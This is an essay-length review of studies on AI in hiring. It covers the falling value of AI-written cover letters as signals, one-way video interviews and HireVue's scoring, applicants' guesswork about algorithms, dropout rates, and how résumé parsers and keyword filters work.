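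The recruiters also treated AI text differently depending on who supplied it. They often passed on their own AI summaries without checking them but regarded signs of AI in a résumé as a warning. They had some reason to do so, because an applicant, unlike a note-taking program, has a motive to make a good impression. But a summary can be wrong, and the recruiter is the only person likely to check it.

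Nobody in the study tested whether the résumés recruiters suspected really came from AI. The recruiters' accounts show that they had become suspicious, but not whether written applications had become less informative.

### What a cover letter used to tell employers

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study coding jobs worth $30 to $250 on Freelancer.com, where workers bid a price and send a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

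Their argument uses a theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. A signal that is useless in itself can still be informative if able people can produce it more easily than others. For example, an employer who needs a website has no use for a well-written proposal, but can infer ability from it if a good coder can quickly write something specific about the job and a weak coder would struggle to. The employer can no longer do this if AI lets both of them produce such a proposal with one click.

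To measure this signal, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal with a score of 0, 1 or 2. Five asked whether the proposal dealt with the particular job, and these counted double. Four asked about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal that was almost identical to another by the same worker got zero on the five job-specific questions. They then scaled the total to a maximum of 18:

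score = 18/28 × (2 × job-specific points + general points)

A flawless letter that a worker pastes into every application gets only the 8 general points, which scale to about 5 out of 18 (8 × 18/28). A flawless tailored letter gets all 18. The average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 after March 2024.

Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. By 2024, it helped only as much as bidding about $15 less. A high score also no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the most tailored ones had typically taken the least time to write. These findings support the recruiters' distrust of polished applications, at least in this market.

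Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because able coders tend to charge more and employers have little to compare except price. The real effect may have been smaller, because employers still valued tailored proposals somewhat in 2024.

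### What employers look at instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same platform reacted when it launched its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it. Experienced employers changed their behavior more than inexperienced ones.

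These employers could use the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, instead of relying on a general impression. They paid more attention to the score, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Ordinary recruiters have no such score, but they do have references and past employers. If they rely more on these, they will probably favour established workers over newcomers, as Cui and colleagues suggest for the platform. Total hiring and wages showed no clear change in the five months after the launch.

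In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked evaluators to judge the writers' expertise. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average, though AI does not always make applications less informative. Evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, also rose by 6–9%, which suggests that they trusted the pitches less.

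But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT made the judgments more accurate. The effect depends on whom AI helps most. Suppose an expert's pitch deserves 8 points and a novice's deserves 4. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, and the two become harder to tell apart. Now suppose the expert writes poor English and gets only 5 points unaided. If AI adds 4 points for this expert and 1 for the novice, the gap grows from 1 point to 4. Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT did help experts more than novices among these writers. A recruiter who dismisses every polished application may therefore be discarding useful information about people who know the job but struggle with English.

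### More applications and some fake applicants

The loop should also produce more applications. On Freelancer.com, the average job post attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. According to the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), employers of graduates in Britain received an average of 86 applications per vacancy in 2022/3 and 140 in each of the next two years, and the latest figure is 141 (ISE, 2026).

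This looks more like a single rise that levelled off than a spiral, though averages can hide large differences between employers. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026), written for ISE, identifies AI as only one of four causes. The other three are an 8% fall in graduate vacancies, worried students applying to more sectors, and some employers lowering their academic requirements to attract a wider range of people. Recruiters can't tell these causes apart from the number of applications alone.

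ISE found that the share of employers that had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates rose from 78% in 2024 to 85% in 2025 and 92% in 2026. The most common forms were unauthorised use of AI in interviews and online assessments. Because the figure combines suspected and confirmed cases, it is better evidence of distrust than of cheating. Employers may also have caused some of the confusion about acceptable uses of AI, since only 55% gave candidates guidance on them in 2025, compared with 82% in 2026.

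Some applicants really are fake. Two of the American recruiters complained about the time they spent detecting fraud or checking whether an applicant was a real person. HR Dive reports that in April 2026 the US Justice Department announced prison sentences of nine years and almost eight years for two Americans who had helped North Korean IT workers pose as US residents and get remote jobs at more than 100 employers. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such threats, counted over 320 companies that such workers had infiltrated in 12 months, 220% more than before, according to Fortune (2025).

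Identity fraud is a different problem from a polished résumé, however, and a recruiter's gut feeling is a poor defence against either. According to the Department of Justice, identity fraud schemes typically use stolen identities, false websites and accomplices in the United States. An employer has to verify documents and locations to detect them, since résumé formatting such as bold type doesn't show whether the applicant exists.

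### How bias may return

Several recruiters hoped that AI would make hiring fairer. The director with the faulty rubric wanted to get past his recruiters' biases and find candidates they would have overlooked. The chief executive had not wanted to hire one applicant, because someone on her team knew the person. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on a take-home assessment, and the company hired her. The chief executive concluded that ChatGPT was unbiased.

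The story shows that a shortlist can make someone reconsider an objection, but establishing that ChatGPT treats groups equally would require many comparable applicants. The objection may not even have been a bias, since an employer can reasonably worry about favouring a colleague's acquaintance.

Vibe checks could undo such gains. Recruiters who feared that AI would replace them often said that, unlike them, it could not understand a company's culture. One described knowing the "microculture" of each team and therefore who would fit in. But people easily mistake similarity to themselves for fit, and a feeling is hard to challenge. For this reason, MultiCo's HR staff had made managers explain what they meant by "cultural fit". One of the American recruiters saw the danger in her own judgments and said that her bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring".

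People may also suspect some groups of using AI more than others. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed online participants profiles of invented freelancers with different names and photographs, each with a press release as a writing sample. When participants suspected that a sample was AI-generated, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the freelancer. The study found some evidence that they suspected men more than women, and people with East Asian names more than people with white American names.

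Kadoma and colleagues found no evidence that participants who suspected an applicant of using AI penalised one group more than another. The participants were crowd workers, not recruiters, and did not have to defend a choice to a client. The experiments provide stronger evidence that suspicion reduces applicants' chances of being hired than that it harms particular groups more. Showing that bias has returned would require comparing recruiters' hires before and after they turned to vibe checks, which nobody has yet done.

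*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* finds that language models used to screen résumés favour AI-written ones, which can disadvantage applicants who write their own. It also finds that employers can reduce this effect by giving the models better instructions or having several models vote.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar preference regardless of the candidate's quality. The distortion described in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) arises when both sides use generative AI, as they do in the recruiters' loop. The software may then screen out applicants who write without AI, while those who use it may pass the screening but look suspicious to the recruiter.

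### Asking candidates to show their work

Recruiters who distrust documents can test skills directly instead of relying on instinct. *Four Years of GenAI* describes how people who hire software developers have changed their methods.

Only 27% of the hiring professionals in *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) were confident that their practices could identify genuine skill. Interviews were moving towards live tasks in which candidates explain their work. Some of the professionals considered these tasks hard to fake, even with AI. The hospital group could ask each payroll candidate to find three errors in a payslip and explain how they would correct them. A recruiter can score the answer, and a rejected candidate can dispute the score, neither of which is possible when the recruiter relies on a general impression.

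Recruiters have little time for live tasks when 140 people apply, so some employers let AI conduct the interview. *Better Together* (2025), which used the platform of the AI recruiting firm micro1, argues that such an interview "disciplines skill claims that resumes routinely overstate". The AI flagged candidates who listed a required technology but seemed unfamiliar with it when questioned. An outside expert who had not seen the AI's ratings helped validate them.

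The results of a larger field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel are more hopeful than the recruiters' accounts. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Among the 53,660 people assigned directly to a human or to AI, those in the AI group received more job offers, and more of them started work and stayed in the short term. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire. The firm used AI for one defined stage and compared the results with those of human interviewers, whereas most of the recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* had added AI to their work piece by piece and had no such comparison.

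## Applicants who interview with a recording machine

The AI interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment talked with each applicant. In a one-way video interview, applicants talk to a webcam and nobody answers. Researchers have interviewed applicants about these interviews, read thousands of their Reddit posts and, in one large experiment, counted how many gave up.

### Fifteen minutes with a webcam

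Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe one commercial platform in detail. They do not name it, but more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, were using it at the time of their study in 2024. If the hospital group used this platform, our payroll clerk's interview would go roughly like this:

1. The clerk gets an email with a link. It explains how long the interview takes and whether software or the hiring team will assess the answers.
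2. The first question appears. It asks about a time when the clerk did the right thing although there were easier options. The clerk has one minute to practise.
3. The recording starts and runs for up to two minutes. The clerk describes reporting an overpayment that nobody else had noticed. Nobody nods, or asks how the manager reacted.
4. The next question appears. After five questions, and at most 15 minutes, the interview is over.
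5. The platform uploads the recording and converts the speech to text, and the software scores the text.

Two programs process the transcript before it gets a score. A language model turns the whole answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. A simpler program, called a binary bag of words, records which words occur and ignores their order. A third program, a ridge regression, combines these results, which developers call features:

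score = starting value + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Developers chose the weights so that the scores came close to those human experts had given in more than 125,000 earlier interviews. "Ridge" refers to a penalty on large weights, which stops the model from relying too heavily on a few features. Each answer gets one score from 0 to 5 for communication and another for a competency, such as dependability or composure. The final score is an average of these.

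MultiCo's model learned from employees' appraisals, while this one learned from experts' opinions of interview answers. A high score therefore means that trained raters would probably have liked the clerk's answers, but it doesn't directly measure how well the clerk would run a payroll.

Because of the bag of words, particular words can also affect a candidate's score. In one example from the tool's description, saying "team" raises the score for teamwork. A clerk who fixed a problem "with my team" might therefore score slightly higher than one who fixed it "with Ana and Joseph from accounts". Both may still get credit from the language model, and the description does not include the size of the bonus.

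### HireVue's move from faces to transcripts

The best-known vendor of these interviews is HireVue. According to Ethical Systems' *The Problem with Hiring Algorithms*, Mark Newman co-founded the company in 2004, at age 20, when few people had webcams. It made $100,000 in its first five years, but by 2012 it had about 200 clients, including Nike, Starbucks and Walmart.

HireVue later added software that assessed the recordings. According to a 2019 trade description quoted in *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy* (Grenier and Chartier-Edwards, 2024), the software looked for a combination of body language, tone and keywords, and compared each candidate with about four million video interviews of top candidates. Also in 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission,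 which enforces consumer protection law. EPIC objected that HireVue judged applicants by their appearance "by means of an opaque, proprietary algorithm".

HireVue's *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments Psychometrics and Machine Learning* (2020) still described using machine learning "to detect personality traits from diverse data sources". But in January 2021, *Wired* reported that the company had stopped analysing faces. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the analysis "was adding some value to customers, but it wasn't worth the concern". He conceded that the feature had become a liability, but did not concede that it had never worked.

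HireVue kept analyzing voices for a time, according to Grenier and Chartier-Edwards, and the lawsuits continued. A 2022 class action accused the company of violating an Illinois law on biometric data. In 2023, an applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts, arguing that its use of HireVue could break a state law on lie detectors.

The company now says, in *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, that its AI scores only the transcript of a video answer, not facial expressions, body language, appearance, background or tone of voice. It says that candidates can opt out and that recruiters always make the final decision. European Union law now bans emotion recognition at work, so vendors have legal as well as commercial reasons to avoid analyzing faces.

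The one-way interview also has a new competitor, the AI interviewer that talks with candidates. HireVue launched one in June 2026, three months after announcing that it had bought the technology behind Hireguide, a specialist in such tools. Zoom sells an in-between product, in which an AI agent asks everyone the same questions and scores or summarises the answers by the employer's criteria. In *AI Hiring Agents*, HireVue promises to make candidates "feel seen, not screened".

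### "Kind of like you are a robot"

Zahira Jaser and three colleagues put this question to young job seekers in Britain. University of Sussex's *Automated job interviews and the implications for young jobseekers* (2021) summarises their interviews, along with their study of what platforms and employers publish. They arrange job interviews on a spectrum of depersonalisation:

- a meeting in person
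- a live video call
- a recording that a person assesses
- a recording on which AI makes a recommendation
- a recording on which AI makes the decision

Candidates felt more dehumanised the more automated the interview was. But an applicant at home with a webcam would see much the same thing in the last three cases.

Candidates behaved rigidly because they tried to do what they thought the software would reward. "You just have to keep going, kind of like you are a robot," one said. Another tried to smile at a webcam for 30 or 40 minutes and called it "honestly very much a show". Being told to act naturally made things worse, because they then had to perform naturalness too. Elliott, a 21-year-old graduate quoted in the University of Sussex's *Artificial Intelligence in the job interview process is impacting young jobseekers* (2022), felt "maybe a bit of dread" because "you're just talking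 to a camera".

Most of the candidates could not work out why they had passed or failed, and many waited months for an answer. Yet the candidates also idealised the technology as objective and efficient. Jaser and colleagues trace this partly to the platforms, which advertise fairness but keep their methods secret, so candidates could not check whether the software was objective.

The policy brief does not state how many people the team interviewed. Ordinary interviews make people stiff too, but the recorded format seems to differ in that candidates could not see anyone's reactions, which might have helped them relax or adjust their answers.

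### Advice from people who are also guessing

Applicants who get no information from the employer look for it elsewhere. In February 2023, Grenier and Chartier-Edwards collected every Reddit post they could find that mentioned HireVue. They give the total as 139 in one place and 132 in another, but by either count the great majority came from r/recruitinghell, a forum for complaints about job hunting. They also transcribed 16 YouTube videos by self-described human resources experts.

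Reddit users disagreed about basic facts, such as whether the camera kept recording between answers and whether recruiters watched the videos at all. They also discussed what colour to wear. One user recommended sounding "super excited, super enthusiastic", and another believed the software favoured people with clear-cut facial expressions. Some shared code that revealed the questions in advance.

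The YouTube experts were not much better informed. Most still warned about facial analysis, although HireVue had said it no longer used it. Some admitted they didn't know how the platform worked, but considered themselves qualified because they had coached people for other interviews. They recommended a good microphone, a tidy background and "watching yourself back and noting what you're doing wrong".

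Grenier and Chartier-Edwards use the term "nonknowledge", which the sociologist David Beer took from the philosopher Georges Bataille, for what lies beyond people's ability to know and makes them uneasy when they notice it. Applicants fill this gap with myths, which they trade with each other. Someone may ask for tips before an interview and return afterwards to give them, gaining some standing on the forum and perhaps a feeling of control. The advice helped individuals try to beat the system, but the researchers saw no organised protest come of it.

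This account of the trade in advice is convincing, but the explanation for it is less so. Grenier and Chartier-Edwards argue that neural networks are inherently unexplainable, which makes stable knowledge about them impossible. But a company can tell applicants whether a neural network scores their smiles without explaining how the network works, and HireVue's website now does so in one sentence. Much of what applicants did not know was information that companies had not given them.

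A larger study shows that attitudes to these interviews vary widely between forums. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), Sakib, Rayasam and Dey gathered posts and comments written on 11 subreddits between January 2023 and March 2025. A language model picked out 18,285 entries about one-way AI interviews, and three people coded samples of them by hand. On r/recruitinghell, 38% of the entries were about feeling disrespected and 6% were positive. On r/careerguidance, the figures were 14% and 26%. Grenier and Chartier-Edwards had therefore studied applicants on one of the forums where they were angriest.

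Sakib and colleagues also interviewed 17 people, 14 of them students, who had each done at least two AI interviews. Nine had deliberately used keywords, and five had exaggerated their energy or expressions, for example by forcing a smile or holding eye contact. One prepared "like a hackathon", with "calm face, solid voice, keywords on cue". Another compared the interview to "a test without being told the rules" and wondered whether to smile, what to wear and when to look away.

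HireVue's current description of its scoring makes it possible to check some of these guesses, at least for that company:

| What applicants suspected | What some of them did | HireVue's current position |
|---|---|---|
| The software scores facial expressions | Forced a smile | It does not |
| It scores eye contact | Stared at the lens | It does not score body language |
| It scores enthusiasm in the voice | Exaggerated their energy | It does not score tone |
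| It scores the surroundings | Improved the background and lighting | It does not |
| It scores keywords | Worked expected phrases into answers | It scores what the candidate says against the skills for the job |

Only the last guess is close, and the example of the word "team" suggests it has some basis. The other efforts may still have helped, because a recruiter may watch the recording and like the smile, other vendors may score different things, and some of these applicants may have used older software. An applicant usually can't tell which of these applies, so preparing for all of them is reasonable but exhausting.

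Guessing how the system would judge them was harder for some applicants than for others. An interviewee with ADHD spent more time preparing how to act than what to say, and an autistic Reddit user rehearsed every word for fear that the system would see them as wrong. People who spoke English as a second language worried that the software got their words wrong, and one put on an American accent for it. Removing voice analysis doesn't solve this last problem, because a program that scores transcripts still depends on their accuracy.

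Employers raised expectations by calling the interviews "AI-based" or "conversational". People who used ChatGPT every day expected a system that would respond to them, but got a fixed list of questions. Several said they did not object to AI as such. Ten of the 17 interviewees also saw advantages, including flexible hours and the same questions for everyone. One Reddit user preferred recording answers alone to facing four people on Zoom. Sakib and colleagues conclude that applicants accepted the interviews more out of reluctance than trust, which is closer to what Bodó calls reliance.

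### Discipline without a known norm

Applicants who practise smiling at a webcam are correcting their own conduct because someone may be judging it. Those who watch their own recordings to find mistakes also take over the examiner's job. This looks like discipline in Foucault's sense, and the interview combines his three instruments of hierarchical observation, normalizing judgment and examination. However, applicants usually don't know the norm they are judged against, unlike the pupils at the École Militaire whom Foucault describes.

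Foucault's best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, where inmates know how they should behave but never know whether the guard in the central tower is looking. The applicant instead knows that the camera is on but not what counts as good behaviour. Hatim Rahman, whom Grenier and Chartier-Edwards cite, calls the applicant's kind of situation an "invisible cage". Workers under opaque ratings change what they do even though they struggle to tell what the ratings reward or punish.

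Applicants base their guesses on the conventions of an ordinary job interview, such as eye contact, enthusiasm and a tidy appearance, which they learn from coaches and other applicants. Most applicants are therefore following a norm they know well, but one meant for impressing a person. In this respect their rehearsing is discipline, although the vendor did not write the rules and HireVue does not now score most of them.

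Recorded interviews don't train applicants, and Foucault considered training the main purpose of discipline. A rejected applicant who smiled throughout can't tell whether to smile more or less next time, or whether smiling made any difference. They may get better at performing for a camera without getting closer to what the software rewards. This kind of discipline is wasteful because it changes people's behaviour without making them more useful to anyone.

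Publishing the criteria would end some of the guessing, but it might also make the discipline more effective, because everyone could then train for the same standard. Illinois took a step in this direction in 2020 with a law that requires employers to explain, before an AI video interview, how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses. An applicant might be relieved to learn from this explanation that facial expressions don't count, but probably wouldn't learn that using the word "team" does.

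Diefenhardt (2025), in *Automating the managerial gaze*, uses another of Foucault's concepts, governmentality, which depends less on people knowing the norm. It covers the many ways of steering people's conduct, including through statistics about whole populations. Algorithmic governmentality does this through data and software. Applicants don't need to know the standard to be governed in this way, because the employer only has to sort them by how their data compare with other people's.

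Diefenhardt uses HireVue as the main example and traces its methods back to the personnel tests and statistical procedures of the twentieth century. This history is useful because people who debate such tools usually ask whether the scores are objective and accurate. Diefenhardt treats objectivity and accuracy as ideas that grew out of earlier efforts to manage workers with data. A more accurate score would not settle whether employers should measure people in this way. The concept explains how software can sort applicants who know nothing about it, but discipline better explains why applicants rehearse.

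In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Space of Ethics* (2023), Weiskopf and Hansen study people analytics, the use of data about workers to manage them. Using facial recognition and drones as examples, they argue that such technologies close the space for ethical conduct in some ways, for instance by automating decisions or hiding how they work. But people can reopen it by questioning, contesting and resisting the technology. Weiskopf and Hansen therefore disagree with the view, sometimes suggested by philosophers and sociologists who write about algorithmic governmentality, that it leaves people no room to reflect or take responsibility.

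HireVue's history fits this argument quite well. Its facial analysis was hidden inside a proprietary product until campaigners and journalists made it a public issue, and the company then dropped it. The applicants on Reddit did much less to open the system to public debate. They criticised it, but most of their practical advice to one another was about how to get through it.

### Who decides what an answer means

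Another objection to these interviews, which would apply even if the scores were accurate, is that applicants can't find out how their answers have been understood or correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the payroll clerk, asked about teamwork, describes refusing to approve a colleague's figures until the two of them had checked them together. A live interviewer might take this for mistrust, but the clerk could see the frown and explain that the colleague had asked for help. The clerk has no such chance in a recording, and if the recruiter opens only the highest-scoring recordings, a person may never hear the story at all.

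On this view, people have an interest in helping to shape how others see them, not only in getting a correct result. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that we owe each person an "effort at identification", meaning that we should try to see the world from their point of view instead of just labelling them. Scoring people on teamwork also assumes that each person has a fixed amount of it. That assumption makes sense for typing speed, but how someone works with others depends on who they are working with.

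The objection also applies to hiring methods that don't use AI. Personality questionnaires rest on the same assumption, and a person who watches one-way recordings can't ask the clerk anything either. Live interviewers may also misunderstand an answer without showing it. The argument is strongest where a recording replaces every conversation and weaker where it is only used to choose who gets one, though applicants who aren't chosen still lose their chance to explain.

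Bhargava and Assadi ask why organisations hold interviews at all, given that people are bad at predicting performance and algorithms already do better in some areas. They argue that interviews have a purpose beyond prediction. Their theory is based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work on the value of choice.

Small design changes can give applicants back some control. Sakib and colleagues built their own interview program and tested versions of it on 180 people, in six groups of 30. Letting people edit their answers made them feel more competent and more in control. Letting them re-record was useful but sometimes frustrating, and offering both made it harder to decide what to do. These options help applicants submit the answer they meant to give, though they still can't discuss it with anyone.

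### Who drops out

Avery and colleagues measured how many applicants give up when asked for a one-way interview. In spring 2024, they advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants that they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned them a next step.

| Next step | People invited | Share who completed it |
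|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| One-way audio or video interview | 2,535 | 40% |

The one-way interview lost more than half of the people who would otherwise have continued. Part of this gap must come from effort, since clicking a link is much easier than answering five questions. The Zoom group is a fairer comparison. It was small, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 77%, but even 59% is far above 40%. The live interview was also less flexible, since applicants had to book a time.

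Strong applicants were about as likely to leave as everyone else, which matters more to employers than losing only weak or half-interested ones. Among applicants whose résumés scored in the top quarter, 89% confirmed their interest when they only had to click a link, while 40% completed a one-way interview. Women were as likely as men to click the link, but completed one-way interviews about 5 percentage points less often. HireVue's 2020 paper had advertised such formats as "more engaging" than traditional questionnaires.

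Avery and colleagues also told half of the one-way group that AI would assess their answers and the other half that people would. Completion rates differed by 3 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. This supports what some applicants said in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, that they objected less to AI than to talking to nobody. Video put off slightly more people than audio.

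To find out why people left, the team showed 606 workers in suitable occupations one of the job advertisements and an invitation to either a live or a one-way interview. Those invited to a one-way interview thought 35% of applicants had received the same invitation, while those invited to a live interview thought 21% had. The one-way group also rated their interview less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. They did not expect it to take more effort or the job to pay less, and discomfort with technology did not clearly explain their answers. They seem to have inferred that an invitation means little because an employer who can interview everyone at no cost probably does.

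### Who gets the better scores

About a thousand applicants finished their one-way interviews. The platform's AI scored every interview from its transcript, and four experienced recruiters, who did not know about the AI, scored the same interviews from the recordings. The AI gave women and members of under-represented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. If an employer had shortlisted the top quarter, men would have made up 63% of the recruiters' list and 48% of the AI's.

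To find out which list was better, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found roughly 80% of them. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. For recruiters' scores, the difference was 4 points, and those scores added almost nothing to the prediction once the AI score was known.

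The recruiters seem to have made up their minds early. Their scores for the first answer had a correlation above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Candidates who answer the first question well may also answer the others well, but the recruiters' later scores also did little to improve the prediction. Their scores also drifted over the day and became less informative towards the evening.

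These results seriously challenge the assumption that a human judge would be fairer, but they are more modest than they first appear. The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and its advantage over the recruiters' scores in the same model was borderline statistically significant. Finding a job also doesn't show that an applicant will do it well. Because so many large employers use this platform, the same software may have assessed some of these applicants again elsewhere. Its scores would then partly have predicted its own later decisions.

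### Disliking an interview and taking it anyway

Jabarian and Henkel's results seem to contradict the evidence that applicants drop out. Their *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports that AI interviews increased job offers by 12% and the number of applicants still in the job after 30 days by 17%. When the firm let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally.

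The most important difference is that this AI talked with applicants in real time and could respond to what they said, which is what people in the other studies missed most. Some applicants chose it over a human recruiter, but that doesn't show they would have chosen a one-way recorded interview. The firm was also hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines, where applicants may have had different alternatives from American programmers. Human recruiters still judged the interviews, so the experiment shows that AI can conduct a good interview, but not that it can score one.

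Even with a silent webcam, disliking the interview and completing it are compatible. Avery and colleagues assume that an applicant goes ahead if

chance of success × value of the job − cost of the interview ≥ value of the alternatives.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the payroll job is worth 1,000 points to the clerk, the interview takes away 50 in time and discomfort, and an evening spent on other applications is worth 100. With a 20% chance of success, the interview is worth 150 points (0.20 × 1,000 − 50), so the clerk records it. If the clerk concludes from the format that the employer has invited nearly everyone, and lowers the estimated chance to 12%, the interview is worth only 70 points and the clerk closes the browser. A second clerk, who has no other vacancies to apply for, might value that evening at only 10 points and would then complete the interview at the same odds, while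 disliking it just as much. A high completion rate is therefore poor evidence that applicants are content, since they may complete the interview only because they need the work.

The software compares answers and does not measure comfort, so an applicant who felt ridiculous may still do well by giving a clear example of meeting a difficult goal. Women in the Monash experiment were more likely than men to abandon one-way interviews, but those who stayed got higher scores from the AI. An employer that looked only at the shortlist would see many women on it, and would have to check the list of invitations to notice how many had left.

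## Job seekers who face automated screening

Before applicants get a link to a one-way interview, the employer screens their online forms, résumés and test scores. Those who are rejected often get a form letter or no reply. A job seeker quoted in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) called "the complete lack of meaningful feedback after rejections" the most frustrating part of applying. Without an explanation, applicants have to work out for themselves what went wrong.

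### What a parser and a filter do

A parser splits a résumé into database fields by extracting the text from the file, looking for headings such as "Education", and recognising dates, employers and job titles by their patterns. Suppose our payroll clerk's résumé has two columns, with jobs on the left and dates on the right. A parser that reads straight across the page will keep each job with its dates, but one that reads the whole left column first may separate them, and the clerk's record could then show no experience.

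If a recruiter searches for "payroll" and "reconciliation", a keyword filter leaves out a clerk who wrote "checked payroll totals against the bank statement". *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) calls this vocabulary mismatch and reproduces it in a simulation. Because the simulation used synthetic résumés and a simplified filter, it shows how such a filter goes wrong but not how many real applicants it wrongly excludes.

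Many forms also contain knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence, to which the wrong answer means automatic rejection.

An applicant can rarely tell these causes apart, or distinguish them from an ordinary human decision. The hospital group might turn down our clerk in any of these ways:

| What happened | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| The clerk answered "no" to a question about weekend work, and the employer's rule rejected the application | A form letter within minutes |
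| The recruiter's keyword search missed the résumé | Silence |
| The software ranked the clerk 90th of 140, and the recruiter stopped reading at 40 | Silence, or a form letter weeks later |
| The recruiter read the résumé and preferred someone else | Silence, or a form letter weeks later |

### Beliefs about automatic rejection

The research on résumé screening discussed here does not support the claim, common in job-search advice, that software rejects 75% of résumés before a person sees them. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) says it is unclear how much screening software prolongs job searches, if at all, and its own measurements come from simulations. The claim also conflates résumés that a rule rejected with those that a recruiter never opened. Nor does a high number of rejections show that software caused them, since an employer with 140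 applications for one job will turn down 139 people whether or not it uses software.

The speed of a rejection is also an unreliable clue to how the decision was made. A rejection that arrives within minutes is probably automatic, but it may depend on one answer in the form rather than an assessment of the résumé. If the employer sends its letters in batches, a rejection that arrives after three weeks may also be automatic.

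Job seekers also hear rules about formatting, and *Applicant Tracking Systems* (El Touny, 2026) lists some that forbid certain fonts, tables, columns, photographs and file types. Some of these rules are sensible, since a parser can misread an unusual layout. But parsers differ, and applicants seldom know which one an employer uses, so they follow every rule they have heard.

Many applicants also believe that more keywords are better. *Decision Traces* (2026) compared the keywords in résumés at one insurance company with how well its sales agents later performed. Of 3,597 keywords, 70% were associated with worse performance. For the median keyword, agents who had it on their résumés had about 25% lower odds of doing well (odds ratio 0.749). Agents with more keywords also sold slightly less, perhaps because some had padded their résumés, but the number of keywords explained less than 1% of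 the variation in sales.

These results give employers reason to be wary of filtering by keyword, but they probably understate how useful keywords are. A company can only measure the sales of people it hired, and those it hired without the usual keywords presumably impressed it in some other way.

Keywords may still help an applicant get noticed. For *Finding the Magic Sauce*, Lashkari and Cheng (2023) interviewed ten recruiters and eight job seekers in the technology industry between May 2021 and May 2022. One job seeker, who got fewer interviews than expected and waited about three weeks for the first, heard from more recruiters after learning to copy words from each job description into the résumé. But a technical director who recruited staff said that a résumé with too much detail "becomes a keyword bomb", which counted against the candidate. Keywords that get a résumé through a search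 can therefore annoy the person who reads it. This balance has become harder to strike because some recruiters now suspect that polished résumés are written by AI.

### What computing students thought was fair

For a larger study, Armstrong and Metaxa (2025), in *Navigating Automated Hiring*, surveyed 448 computing students at three universities in Philadelphia. The students read 15 short descriptions of hiring processes, which combined three tasks (a coding test, a résumé review and a behavioural interview) with five ways of dividing the work:

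- people assess everyone
- AI assesses everyone and people review all its decisions
- AI assesses everyone and people review only the rejections
- AI assesses everyone and people review only the acceptances
- AI decides alone

Students rated each process from 1 to 5 for fairness, and again for whether they would want to go through it themselves. They rated AI alone lowest for every task. They accepted automation most readily for coding tests and least readily for interviews, which one student feared would become "a soulless computer guessing game". They usually rated their willingness to go through a process slightly lower than its fairness, so some apparently considered a process fair enough for others but didn't want it for themselves.

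If people were to review only some of the AI's decisions, students wanted them to review the rejections, and rated this about half a point fairer than reviewing the acceptances. Armstrong and Metaxa point out that employers have the opposite incentive. An employer that advances a bad candidate wastes an interview or makes a poor hire. If it wrongly rejects a good candidate, it can usually hire another, but the rejected student still loses the job.

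Most students knew that such tools existed, but 77% did not know how employers had used their data, and 83% had received no feedback from the algorithms. Only 47% reported experience with automated résumé readers, compared with 63% for online coding tests. The true figure for résumé readers is probably higher, because software can read a résumé without the applicant knowing, whereas an applicant has to take a coding test.

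### Which strategies went with job offers

The students had applied to 45 companies on average, but half had applied to 17 or fewer and one to 600. Armstrong and Metaxa examined whether the students' strategies were linked to getting at least one offer.

| Strategy | Share of students | Clear link to an offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Practised for coding tests | 69% | No |
| Got at least one referral | 57% | No, but students with referrals for a larger share of their applications did better |
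| Applied to more than 20 companies | 50% | No |
| Added keywords from the job description | 42% | No |
| Checked the résumé with a scanner | 26% | No |

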